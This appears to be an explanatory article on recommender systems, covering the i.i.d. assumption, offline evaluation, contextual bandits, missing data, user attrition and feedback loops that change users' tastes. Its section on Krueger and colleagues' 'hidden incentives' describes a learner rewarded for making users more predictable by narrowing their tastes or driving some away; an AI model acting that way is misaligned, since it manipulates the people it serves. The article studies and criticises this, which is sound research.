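# Recommender systems that change their own data: the i.i.d. assumption and deployment-induced distribution shift

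## How a recommender learns from data it helped to create

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a person next from a collection too large to look through. Video feeds, music services, online shops and news apps all use recommenders. Most now rely on machine learning. Engineers fit a statistical model to records of users' past behavior, and the model predicts what users will do next. But users can only click, skip or like what they are shown, and the recommender chooses much of that. Its earlier choices therefore shape the data it later learns from, and they may also change the users themselves.

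Much of machine learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed source that the learner does not affect. How far a recommender departs from this assumption, and what its designer can do about it, depend on how it shows items and learns from users' responses in practice.

### One turn of the cycle

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with hundreds of millions of daily users, has a pool on the order of a billion videos it could show, as Li, Liu and colleagues report in *KuaiRecV2* (2026). Kuaishou's engineers write in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) that the system handles more than 400,000 requests per second and has less than half a second to answer each one.

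No elaborate model can examine a billion videos that quickly, so large platforms usually narrow the choice in stages. A fast retrieval step (also called candidate generation) selects hundreds or thousands of videos that look roughly suitable. A pre-ranking step removes some of these, and a slower, more accurate ranking model orders the rest. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) describe the same sequence at YouTube in *PLUM*.

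For each remaining candidate, the ranking model estimates how likely this viewer is to respond in various ways, for instance by watching to the end, commenting or following the creator. Something then has to turn these predicted responses into one number. In the production system that serves as the baseline in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025), the number is a product:

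score = f(θ₁, pvtr) × f(θ₂, pctr) × …

Here pctr and pvtr are the predicted probabilities of a click and a view, f is a simple smooth function, and the θs are weights that control how much each response counts. Kuaishou has hundreds of such goals, some of which conflict, and its engineers found it hard to set the weights by hand. OneRec, their newer system, uses a neural network to learn a blend that varies from user to user, but people at the company still decide which responses count as success.

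The app shows the videos with the highest scores, perhaps with some adjustment for variety or to give new uploads a chance. Researchers call the whole rule for selecting a user's items, from retrieval to final order, the *recommender policy*. The rule is often partly random, so a person who opens the app twice within a minute might get two different feeds.

Some platforms have begun to merge the stages. OneRec generates a short code for each recommended video directly from the user's history, much as a language model generates words. In mid-2025 it handled about a quarter of Kuaishou's requests. YouTube uses a similar method, adapted from Google's Gemini language models, for retrieval only. These models also learn from what users did with earlier feeds, so the cycle continues.

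The viewer on the bus watches the first video to the end, skips the second and taps "like" on the third. The platform stores all of this in its *log*, the record of who was shown what and how they responded. The dataset that Li and colleagues released contains 484 million such records, from about 124,000 Kuaishou users over 30 days, with labels for short views, complete views, likes, comments and a negative response called "hate". YouTube counts more than 80 billion signals a day, including dislikes, "not interested" clicks and answers to satisfaction surveys. It also uses the videos that viewers ignored.

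Raw logs must be processed before a model can learn from them. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe how engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, match each action with the stored description of its user and item. A shopper may buy something days after first seeing it, so this matching can involve a long wait. Items that got no response vastly outnumber those that got one, so the engineers drop a share of them from the training data and correct the model's predictions afterwards to account for this.

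*Training* means adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its predictions fit the examples better. Engineers measure the fit with a *loss*, a number that is larger for worse predictions. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model assigned a click a probability of 0.8 and the viewer clicked, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the viewer skipped, it is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61.

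YouTube's model uses a version of this loss. For every video that a user clicked, He and colleagues add up the loss over the tokens of that video's code, one token at a time:

L = −Σₜ r(user, video) · log P(tokenₜ | context, history, earlier tokens)

The factor r is a hand-designed reward that gives some clicks more weight than others. In practice, the engineers save computation by sampling clicks according to r and then weighting the sampled clicks equally. The model trains on roughly 250 million examples a day, and the older retrieval model it supplements trains on several billion.

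*Deployment* means using the trained model on live traffic. The updated model then selects the feed for the ride home, the viewer responds to it, and those responses go into the log.

### What the log leaves out

People also search, follow links and open channels they subscribe to, and YouTube adds this activity to the log. But where a feed is the main way into a platform, the log depends strongly on the recommender, as Kuaishou's engineers describe.

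A *probability distribution* specifies how likely each possible case is. For a video platform, a case might be a combination of a viewer, a video and a response, and the distribution would give the frequency of each combination. The engineers write that after its first phase of training, OneRec fits only the distribution of items that users had been shown, which the platform's previous recommender had picked. In their view, imitating that record could never raise the new model's performance above the old one's limit.

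To get past this limit, OneRec's developers let the model propose videos itself. OneRec generates 512 candidates for each of a random 1% of the users in its training stream, a second model scores them, and training shifts OneRec towards the candidates that score well. This widens the range of videos the system learns from, but the benefit is limited because the scoring model was also trained on recorded responses. Its score for a video unlike any that this kind of viewer has been offered is an extrapolation.

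The other remedy is *exploration*, which means showing items whose reception is uncertain, partly to learn from the response. Without it, a wrong guess can persist. The model might underrate gardening videos for some viewer, so the policy never shows one and the log never records the click that would have corrected the model. Some of these experiments will bore people, so every platform has to weigh exploration against exploiting the preferences it has already recorded. Li and colleagues find this trade-off especially sharp for systems that update continually, because new videos arrive every day with no history.

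### Two meanings of "online learning"

Both theorists and engineers say that recommenders learn "online", and they mean different things.

In learning theory, online learning is a protocol for a game played in rounds. In each round, the learner makes a prediction or a choice, receives the outcome, incurs a loss and updates before the next round. Theorists don't need a live system to study how the total loss grows with the number of rounds, and under what assumptions about where the outcomes come from.

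Engineers use the phrase for updating a model while it serves users. In batch training, by contrast, they store the data and retrain the model from time to time. At ByteDance, Liu and colleagues stream fresh user actions into training and copy the most rapidly changing parameters to the live system every few minutes. *PROMISE* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase in the same way for models that train on live logs from Kuaishou, where more than 400 million daily users produce about 50 billion interactions a day.

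The ByteDance engineers updated their model often because people's interests change quickly, perhaps from one minute to the next, so a model fitted to last week's behaviour is already out of date. They tested this on a public dataset of seven days of advertising clicks. They trained a model on the first five days and cut the last two into consecutive slices. On each slice they first measured the model's predictions and then trained on it, which is close to the theorist's protocol. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. The average AUC was 79.66% with updates about every five hours and 79.80% with updates every half hour. With no updates after day five, it was about 79.4%.

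So frequent updates help, though only slightly in this test. But the clicks in each slice had happened before the experiment began, so the model's predictions could not alter them. The simulation therefore reproduces changes that occur independently of the model and leaves out any that the model might cause.

Liu and colleagues also ran a live comparison on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where online training improved AUC by 14 to 18% over batch training on each of seven days. The live test used a different model and different data, so the larger gain should not be read as a measure of the model's influence on users.

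### When the distribution moves

*Distribution shift* is any change in the data distribution over time. On a video platform it can be rapid. Li and colleagues trained a model on Kuaishou's data one day at a time and repeatedly tested it on interactions from the first day. They measured its success rate as the share of cases in which the right video was among its top 50 suggestions. This rate had fallen by more than half after one further day of training, and by more than 99% by the seventh day. Mixing a small sample of old examples into each day's training preserved about 8% of the original success rate. Part of the drop comes from the known tendency of neural networks to lose old patterns as they fit new ones. The rest reflects how fast the videos turn over, because the benchmark drops every video that is more than a week old.

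*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) applies two standard categories of shift to recommendation. Here x is the user and the context, a is the item on display, and y is the response. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(x), such as a change in who visits. An outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract readers with extreme views and lose moderate ones, even if no individual reader changes. *Concept shift* is a change in P(y | x, a), the way a given user responds to a given item. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that people who have seen a fake news story find it more believable afterwards, and presumably they also become more likely to click on similar stories.

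Shifts also differ in their cause. In *exogenous shift*, something other than the deployed system changes the data, as when a crash-prediction model trained on summer data is used on snowy roads in winter. When the system causes the change, the result is *deployment-induced shift*, which Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. Either cause can produce either kind of change. Readers may leave a news app because of its feed or because a rival has launched, and a viewer's taste may change because of the recommendations or because of a new baby.

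Viewers' interests may change on their own, or a recommender may change them by helping to decide what they watch. Platforms tend to describe only the first kind of drift. YouTube, for example, tells creators that their audience's interests "will naturally evolve" and that its system adapts. That is surely true of many changes, but the log alone is often not enough to distinguish the two causes, because a viewer who took up cooking independently and a viewer whom the feed drew into cooking videos may leave identical records.

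### The problem as stated in 2019

Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues described the general problem in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, presented at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. Machine learning systems have a great deal of influence on the world, they wrote, but their algorithms commonly assume that they have none. Their example was content recommendation, where developers rely on the i.i.d. assumption (roughly, that every example is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution). But the choice of content can change users' perceptions and preferences, "or even drive them away", which shifts the distribution of users.

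The abstract then separates two problems. The first is how to cope with the shift that follows when engineers train a system offline and then deploy it, which the abstract describes as the aim of a large body of work in reinforcement learning and causal machine learning. The second, which the four researchers chose as their subject, is whether training rewards a learner for causing shift. They call such a reward a hidden incentive and studied it in small simulated environments.

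The 2020 paper shows why this second problem arises. Engineers who judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks can't tell from that figure alone why its accuracy rose. Its predictions may have improved, or its users may have become easier to predict because their tastes narrowed or the unpredictable ones left.

Whether a system's influence on its data is good or bad depends on whether it serves the purpose for which people built the system. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a working collision alarm that prompts drivers to brake. The predicted crashes do not happen, so the alarm has changed its own data as its designers hoped. A recommender that accurately models its own effect on users will cope better with the resulting shift, but this can also make a second problem worse. If its objective rewards predictable users, the recommender will be better able to make users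 predictable.

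## What the i.i.d. assumption says and where recommendation breaks it

Engineers test a recommender on old data to estimate how it will do on new data. They usually rely on the i.i.d. assumption, short for *independent and identically distributed*. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates it with the eligible voters of the United States. To get an i.i.d. sample, a pollster picks one voter uniformly at random from the whole population, then repeats the process, each time picking from the whole population.

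For a learning system, the assumption amounts to three claims:

- The examples are independent. To someone who knows the distribution, one response reveals nothing more about the next.
- All the examples, old and new, come from the same distribution.
- That distribution does not depend on what the learner does.

Textbooks often leave the last claim unstated, because the notation already contains it. They write the expected loss of a model h as

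L(h) = E[ℓ(h, Z)], with Z drawn from P

where Z is an example and ℓ is the loss. P is the same whichever h the engineers deploy. That is harmless for a model that guesses voters' ages, since nobody gets older because of a guess.

Recommendation data can violate each claim separately. A bored viewer may skip ten videos in a row, so the ten responses are not independent. A holiday changes what people watch regardless of the recommender, so data from before and during it are not identically distributed. A feed can also change the distribution itself by tiring people of a topic, which is deployment-induced shift.

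### What the claims buy

Suppose a platform shows a video 10,000 times and gets 3,000 clicks. How far might the true click rate be from 30%? Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound in 1963 that answers this. In the form given in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), it covers n i.i.d. responses between 0 and 1, with true mean μ and observed average m:

Pr(m − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

The same limit applies to underestimates, so the probability of an error of t or more in either direction is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives

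t = √(ln 40 / 2n)

For n = 10,000, t is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The platform can be 95% confident that the true rate lies between 28.6% and 31.4%. Four times as much data would halve the margin.

Engineers usually compare many models, which makes lucky results more likely. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye. For 1,000 prediction rules tested on the same 10,000 examples, the probability that at least one error rate is off by t or more is at most 1,000 times Hoeffding's bound for a single rule. Keeping that probability below 5% widens the margin of error only to 2.3 percentage points.

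Each of the three claims supports a different part of this result. Independence lets the random errors cancel. If the 10,000 responses came from 100 people who each reacted identically 100 times, the platform would in effect have 100 observations and a margin of 13.6 points. The shared distribution makes μ a single rate rather than a blend of, say, weekday and weekend rates. Because the learner's choices don't change the distribution, μ is also the click rate the platform will get after acting on the estimate.

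Independence is the easiest of these to relax. *A Hoeffding Inequality for Finite State Markov Chains* (2020) derives a bound of the same type for Markov chains, sequences in which each observation depends on the one before. The average still converges, but to the long-run average of that particular chain, and a platform that changes its recommender may put its users on a different chain with a different long-run average.

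### Random splits of stored data

Academic researchers mostly test recommenders on stored data, training on one part and testing on the rest. In *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) surveyed 517 papers, which contained 1,497 paper-dataset pairs. In 35.8% of the pairs, the researchers set aside a random share of the interactions for testing. In another 21.2%, they set aside one random interaction per user. Both methods treat interactions as exchangeable, as if their order carried no information. A model may therefore train on someone's Friday clicks and be tested on their clicks from Wednesday, earlier that week.

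Papers on sequential recommenders, which predict the next item from an ordered history, tend to keep each user's interactions in order when splitting the data. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 75 such papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 77.3% tested on users' final interactions. But users stop at different times, so the training data still include events later than some of the test interactions. Splitting everyone's data at a single date removes this leak.

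A split by date also tests whether a model performs well under exogenous change. But like the ByteDance engineers' test on old advertising clicks, it leaves out any change that the model itself would cause. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) makes the related criticism that such tests reward a model for recommending items that users found anyway, and can't properly credit it for recommending good items that they never saw.

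### News logs and contextual bandits

In 2009 the Today Module on Yahoo's front page highlighted one article from a pool of about 20. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated the choice of article as a *contextual bandit*, a model of repeated choice with partial feedback. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with unknown payoffs. In the stochastic version, each round t has three steps:

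1. Nature draws a context x and a potential response to each of the K articles, (x, r₁, …, r_K), from a fixed distribution D, independently of all earlier rounds.
2. The learner observes x, which describes the visitor, and picks an article a.
3. The learner observes only r_a, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and updates.

Bandit theory allows the learner some influence over its data. The learner chooses which response to reveal and may base that choice on everything it has seen, so the resulting log need not be i.i.d. The i.i.d. assumption applies to each round's whole row of potential responses, including those that nobody observes. The learner's choice doesn't affect the potential responses in later rounds.

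Under the i.i.d. assumption, a fixed policy's expected total payoff over T rounds is T times its expected payoff in one round, as Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) note in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*.

The team's *replay* method for testing a new algorithm on an old log relies on the same assumption. Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to a sample of visitors and recorded their responses. The evaluator goes through these records in order. If the new algorithm would have picked the article the visitor saw, the evaluator keeps the record and lets the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise it discards the record. With 20 articles, the evaluator keeps about one record in 20.

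The proof that replay is unbiased goes one round at a time. Given the same history, the next kept record has the same probabilities as the next live event. These probabilities match only if a visitor's potential responses don't depend on which articles the visitor saw earlier, because a returning visitor in the log had previously seen random articles, while in live use the same visitor would have seen the new algorithm's earlier picks.

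Li, Chu and colleagues replayed a log of more than 33 million events and found that their algorithm, LinUCB, got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored context. They wrote that the i.i.d. assumption may be reasonable "for different users", which leaves open whether it holds when the same user returns.

In follow-up work, Li, Chu and colleagues compared replay with live results over ten days. In live use, a winning article often stayed up for a while, so returning visitors saw it repeatedly and presumably became less likely to click. The team acknowledged that this violates the i.i.d. assumption, so they counted consecutive views of the same article by the same user as one visit. After this correction, the replayed and live click rates were very close.

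That is good evidence that replay can work in practice. But the correction was possible because the effect came from repeats of the same article, which could be merged. It would not work if seeing one article changed the response to a different article, because there would be no repeats to merge.

### The two-item feed

A small invented example isolates this case. A feed has only two kinds of item: substantive articles and clickbait, whose headlines promise more than the articles deliver. After clickbait, a disappointed reader is less willing to click on anything. The probability of a click depends on the current item and the previous one:

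| Current item | After a substantive item | After clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Substantive | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The platform begins with a feed of only substantive items and a click rate of 0.5. Its engineers then test replacing a few randomly chosen items with clickbait. Since almost every replacement follows a substantive item, they measure a click rate of about 0.7 for the clickbait. Clickbait appears to get far more clicks, so they switch to showing only clickbait, and the click rate falls to 0.3.

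Suppose more generally that the feed picks clickbait with probability p at each position, independently of earlier picks. The click rates are then

clickbait: 0.7 − 0.4p

substantive: 0.5 − 0.3p

all items: 0.5 − 0.1p − 0.1p²

| Share of clickbait | Click rate, clickbait | Click rate, substantive | Click rate, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.6% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
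| 99% | 30.4% | 20.3% | 30.3% |

Clickbait has the higher click rate whatever the mix of items, but the platform gets fewer clicks overall as it shows more clickbait. A clickbait item gets 0.2 more clicks than the substantive item it replaces, but it reduces clicks on the next substantive item by 0.3. In their comparison, the engineers count the gain toward clickbait and the loss toward whatever item follows.

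More data of the same kind does not help. With 10,000 insertions at the 1% level, the margin of error around 69.6% is about 1.4 points, and with a million it is 0.14. The engineers would get a more precise estimate of how readers respond to rare clickbait, but they need to know how readers respond to a feed full of it. The insertions were properly randomized, and the readers' habits never changed. Only the assumption that the distribution is independent of the learner's choices failed badly.

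### How far the objection reaches

The argument against assuming i.i.d. data for recommenders has four premises. First, an estimate from a log reliably predicts live performance only if live responses follow the same distribution as the logged ones. Second, a recommender decides much of what its users have recently seen. Third, what users have recently seen affects how they respond. Fourth, a new policy would show them something different. If all four hold, engineers can misjudge the new policy from the log, no matter how much data it contains.

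Recommenders decide much of what people see, and new policies show them different things. Whether past items affect later responses is an empirical question. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this with 78 paid participants, who each rated the same 50 comics from five series on a nine-point scale. One group saw the series in rotation, and the other saw ten comics in a row from each series. If preferences were fixed, the order should have made no difference. But one political series scored 0.57 points higher in rotation (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), and two other series also showed significant differences.

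People who read comics daily gave higher ratings when each series came in a block, and the rest preferred the series in rotation. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers calculated it by resampling individual ratings, which treats one person's ratings as independent. Even so, the experiment suggests that the order of items can affect ratings within half an hour.

When the i.i.d. assumption fails, the guarantee of reliability no longer applies, but the estimate may still be nearly right. The best defences of ordinary practice start from this possibility.

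**The influence may be small.** *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) defends the assumption by arguing that, in many settings, our actions have little effect over a reasonably short horizon. In its bird-watching example, the birds someone sees today don't depend on which ones they spotted earlier, although news of a rare bird might attract poachers and change the population in the long run.

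This defence can be quantified. If the new policy changes the true click rate by at most δ, an estimate from 10,000 i.i.d. trials is within 1.4 percentage points plus δ of the live rate, with 95% confidence. δ may be negligible for a site where most people visit only once, or for a minor change in ranking. In the two-item feed, it is about 40 points. More data reduces only the sampling error, so ignoring δ is harder to justify on a large platform. With 50 billion independent responses, about the number of interactions Kuaishou records in a day, the sampling error would be under a thousandth of a percentage point.

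Small effects can also add up. If engineers raise the share of clickbait in the two-item feed by one percentage point at a time, each step lowers the overall click rate by between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. A test with 10,000 trials would easily miss a drop that small. After a hundred steps, the click rate has fallen from 50% to 30%.

**Frequent retraining may keep up with the shift.** Gusak and colleagues note that production systems are often retrained daily or weekly, so a model's predictions need to stay accurate only until the next update. This works if responses settle between updates and the aim is to predict what users will do under the current policy. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) analyze systems whose data change partly because of the deployed model and partly for outside reasons. They find that retraining on the latest data works well when the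 shift is mild, but not when it is unpredictable.

But accurate predictions do not ensure a good choice. Suppose the engineers of the two-item feed show the item with the higher measured click rate 99% of the time and the other in a random 1% of cases. They begin with 1% clickbait, measure click rates of 69.6% for clickbait and 49.7% for substantive items, and switch to showing 99% clickbait. The retrained model correctly predicts that clickbait now gets only 30.4%. But substantive items now get 20.3%, because they nearly always follow clickbait, so the feed stays mostly clickbait. The predictions are now accurate, but the platform is left with the worse feed. Lee and Zrnic point out that, in general, a model that best fits the data it produces need not be the best model to deploy.

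**Richer user features may account for the influence.** If the engineers add the previous item to the context x, the four click rates in the first table become fixed properties of the reader. The apparent change in how people respond becomes a change in how often each context occurs. The original experiment already contains the necessary data. Among 10,000 random insertions at the 1% level, about 100 follow another clickbait item. Hoeffding's margin for 100 trials is 13.6 points, which is small enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.7.

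This defence is strong for predicting the next response, provided that the relevant history is recorded and the log contains enough examples of each combination. Often the history isn't recorded. In the Yahoo experiments, LinUCB summarized each visitor in six numbers, five for similarity to broad groups of readers and one constant, none of which recorded the last article the visitor had seen. Leqi and colleagues add that responses may depend on things no platform observes, such as a user's emotions.

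Even with perfect features, a contextual bandit would still choose badly in the two-item feed. After a substantive item, it compares 0.7 with 0.5 and picks clickbait. After clickbait, it compares 0.3 with 0.2 and picks clickbait again. Its predictions are all correct, but it treats the next context as a fresh draw from D when its own choice determined that context. To do better, it would have to subtract the clicks lost on the next item from the value of showing this one.

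## The parts of the data that a recommender changes

In the two-item feed, click rates fell because the recommender changed what readers had just seen. A recommender can also change its data by driving people away, by altering their tastes, or by withholding items so that nobody can respond to them. These effects can look alike in a log, but they call for different remedies. Splitting the distribution of a logged example into three factors helps to tell them apart. For a user x, an item a and a response y,

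P(x, a, y) = P(x) · P(a | x) · P(y | x, a)

Here x is the user and whatever the platform has recorded about them and the moment. P(x) describes which users arrive, P(a | x) what the policy shows them, and P(y | x, a) how they respond. If students make 10% of requests, the policy shows them cooking videos 20% of the time, and they click on 30% of those, then students' clicks on cooking videos make up 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6% of the log.

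The equation holds for any log, but which factors change depends on what x includes. In the two-item feed, for example, adding the previous item to x turns an apparent change in P(y | x, a) into a change in P(x).

### Changes that would have happened anyway

Exogenous shift can also affect any of the three factors. To isolate the deployment-induced part, engineers would have to compare the data that follow a deployment with the data that would have appeared over the same period without it. For a recommender, the comparison is usually with the previous version, since an app has to show something.

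Suppose the click rate on football videos rises from 20% to 30% in the month when a platform launches a new recommender and the World Cup begins. If the rate would have reached 27% under the old recommender, then seven points of the rise are exogenous and three are deployment-induced. A before-and-after comparison gives only the ten-point total. Platforms don't observe the 27% directly, so they run randomised experiments to estimate it.

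The collision alarm deliberately shifts the data by changing P(a | x), where x is the situation on the road, a is whether the alarm sounds, and y is whether there is a crash. Dangerous situations now trigger a warning, so crashes become rarer. P(y | x, a) need not change, since a driver who gets no warning is as likely to crash as before in the same situation.

If someone leaves *a* out of the data, dangerous situations seem to have become safe, and a model retrained on those records would learn to give no warning. Krueger and colleagues cite a real case of this kind from medicine. A model predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for asthmatic patients because they had been receiving more aggressive care. Treating them less aggressively because of that prediction would have been harmful.

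Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two other hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and a high score prompts follow-up care that can keep the patient out of hospital. The other predicts death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted. The second model will look accurate, while the first may look wrong even though it works as intended.

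### Responses that the log never records

A recommender sets P(a | x) by design, so its log mostly contains responses to items it expected people to like.

Suppose a listener would like 200 of the 1,000 songs in a catalogue. A reasonably good recommender plays 40% of the songs this listener likes and 5% of the rest. The log then contains 80 liked songs and 40 others, so the listener seems to like 67% of songs when the true figure is 20%. Holding back part of the log for testing does not reveal the error. A model that predicts the listener will like everything is correct for about 67% of the held-back songs, but only 20% of the catalogue.

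Statisticians distinguish three ways data can be missing. Ratings are missing *completely at random* if their values don't affect which ones are missing. They are missing *at random* if which ones are missing may depend on the recorded ratings but not on the missing ones. They are missing *not at random* if, for instance, people are less likely to rate a song because they dislike it.

A policy that chooses items using only the log can satisfy the second condition, because its choices depend on recorded responses. An analyst who has the whole log can then correct for those choices, for example by weighting responses by their propensities. But users also make choices for reasons the log does not contain, such as when they search for songs they expect to love or decide which ones to rate.

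Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, studied this with listeners to Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service. They asked each participant to rate ten songs drawn at random from 1,000, and compared these ratings with those the same people had given during normal use. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) describes the same pattern in Yahoo's data, where each rating is less common than the one below it when the songs are random.

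Marlin and colleagues checked whether people were harsher in the survey by looking at about 1,700 cases in which someone had rated the same song in both settings. The two ratings agreed well, which suggests that the difference came from the songs. In the accompanying questionnaire, 64.85% of participants said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

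The difference in average ratings and the questionnaire together are strong evidence that the data are missing not at random. Marlin and colleagues' predictions for the random songs also improved when they modelled which ratings go missing. They acknowledge that the difference in averages alone does not prove that the data are missing this way, because a richer model of the recorded ratings might account for it.

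### Users who leave

P(x) changes when a recommender keeps some users and loses others. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022) gives a simple model of this, in which a user who clicks stays for another item and one who doesn't may leave for good, with a probability that depends on the user's type and the item's category.

Suppose two types of user arrive in equal numbers. The first clicks on 80% of items and the second on 40%, and users of both types have a 50% chance of leaving each time they don't click an item. The first type then has a 10% chance of leaving after each item and sees ten items on average, while the second has a 30% chance and sees about 3.3. So the first type supplies three quarters of the log, and the click rate in the log is 70%, compared with 60% averaged across the users who arrived. A model retrained on this log will fit the second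 type less well, which could drive more of them away. Fybish and Susnjak note that in extreme cases such a loop can remove a group from the training data altogether.

These changes take time, so early results can mislead. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, modelled a platform where new users arrive at a constant rate. In each period a user leaves with probability (1 − q)(1 − e), where q is the quality of the recommendations, such as a click rate, and e is a trait the platform can't observe that makes some users more likely to stay.

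In one of Ma's simulations, the platform begins with a quality of 75% for a first segment of users and 25% for a second. Because people in the first segment stay longer, they make up three quarters of all users, and average quality is 62.5%. A new algorithm then raises quality for the second segment to about 44% and lowers it for the first to about 70%. With the existing mix of users, the average rises to 63.7%, so a short test would favour the new algorithm. But the first segment gradually shrinks to about 65% of users. By Ma's formulas, average quality settles at 61.1% and the platform ends up with 3.5% fewer users than it started with. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period, so a developer who watched user numbers for a few periods would also have drawn the wrong conclusion.

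### How interests might reinforce themselves

The third factor, P(y | x, a), changes if recommendations alter people's tastes or beliefs, or bore them. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked what would happen if each recommendation slightly changed a user's interest in the item. They write μₜ(a) for the user's interest in item a at time t, where an item may also be a whole category. In their simulations, the probability of a click is

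φ = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

so a user with zero interest clicks half the time. After each showing, interest changes by a fixed step:

μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) + δ(a) after a click

μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) − δ(a) after no click

The expected change is therefore δ(2φ − 1). If δ is 0.01 and interest is 1, the user clicks 73% of the time and interest rises by 0.0046 on average. If interest is −1, it falls by the same amount on average. At zero the expected change is zero, but chance soon moves the user's interest off zero, and it then tends to keep moving in the same direction. Two people who start out indifferent to politics could therefore end up with opposite levels of interest in it.

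Jiang and colleagues measure the total change in interest as ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes across all items. Interest is *weakly degenerate* if this distance is certain to exceed any given limit eventually, even if it later falls back. It is *strongly degenerate* if the distance is certain to exceed any given limit eventually and then stay above it. For a single item that the system keeps showing, they prove that interest is strongly degenerate if the size of each change in interest is bounded and, once interest is extreme enough in either direction, it keeps moving outward at some minimum average rate.

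The stronger notion of degeneracy is the worrying one. If δ is negative, each click lowers interest, as boredom might, and interest tends to return to zero. It is still weakly degenerate, because an unlikely run of responses will eventually carry it past any limit, but nobody would say this person's tastes are running away. Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random from −0.01 to 0.01 and wrote that interest goes to an extreme for every item, but their theorem supports this only for items with positive δ.

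For those items, an accurate recommender speeds up the process. Suppose an "oracle" knows the user's interests exactly and always shows the five items that interest the user most. The user probably clicks on them and becomes more interested in them, so the same five stay on top. A less accurate system spreads its recommendations over more items and reinforces each one less often.

The paper approximates how fast the distance grows in the long run when every item has the same positive δ and the system shows l of m items at each step. The distance grows by about δ√l per step under the oracle, and by about δl/√m if the system picks items at random. With five items out of 100, random selection still changes the user, but the oracle does so about 4.5 times faster.

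In simulations with 100 items and 5,000 steps, the oracle produced faster change than two standard bandit algorithms that explore, and random selection produced the slowest change. A policy that always showed the items with the highest δ produced faster change than all of them and also maximised clicks in the long run.

Exploration usually slows the process because it spreads recommendations out, but a little exploration sped it up. The oracle can settle on five items the user happened to like at the start, and small random errors helped it find other items that reinforced interest faster. Larger errors slowed the process.

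A growing pool of items can help limit the change in interest. If the number of items grows more slowly than the number of recommendations, the average number of times each item is shown must keep rising. If the pool grows at least in proportion, the system can cap how often it shows each item, and so cap the change in interest, provided it recommends the new items. In the simulations, the change in interest levelled off under random selection and one of the bandit algorithms even with slower-than-proportional growth. Under the other bandit it levelled off only with proportional growth, and under the oracle it did not level off at any growth rate tested. Video apps gain new topics much more slowly than new videos, so this remedy may do little to limit changes in someone's interest in a whole category.

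All of this depends on the assumed update rule. Jiang and colleagues studied one simulated user whose interest in each item was independent of their interest in the others, and point out that real interests are hidden and hard to measure.

### Evidence that recommendations change stated preferences

A small laboratory experiment shows that a recommendation can affect how much people say they like something. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, had 30 people rate songs and later played them ten-second excerpts. Before each excerpt, a recommender predicted that the person would like or dislike it. On a nine-point scale, a "dislike" prediction lowered ratings of songs the person had liked by 0.78 points, and a "like" prediction raised ratings of disliked songs by 0.55. Participants rated each excerpt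 immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. It also tested a label on a song, whereas most feeds influence people mainly through which items they show.

Responses can change even when underlying tastes stay the same. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people as having fixed preferences that they must discover by trying things. Someone who has only heard jazz with a singer can't tell whether they like the jazz or the singing. If the feed offers them instrumental jazz, their clicks may change because they have learned something about their own tastes. A model that predicts clicks would have to adapt whether the person's tastes changed or they only learned more about them, but the difference matters for judging whether the feed harmed them.

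### Clicks meant for the algorithm

People may also click to influence what they see next. A listener might skip a guilty pleasure for fear that the recommender will then play too many songs like it. P(y | x, a) then depends on what the listener believes about the recommender, even if the song and the listener's taste stay the same.

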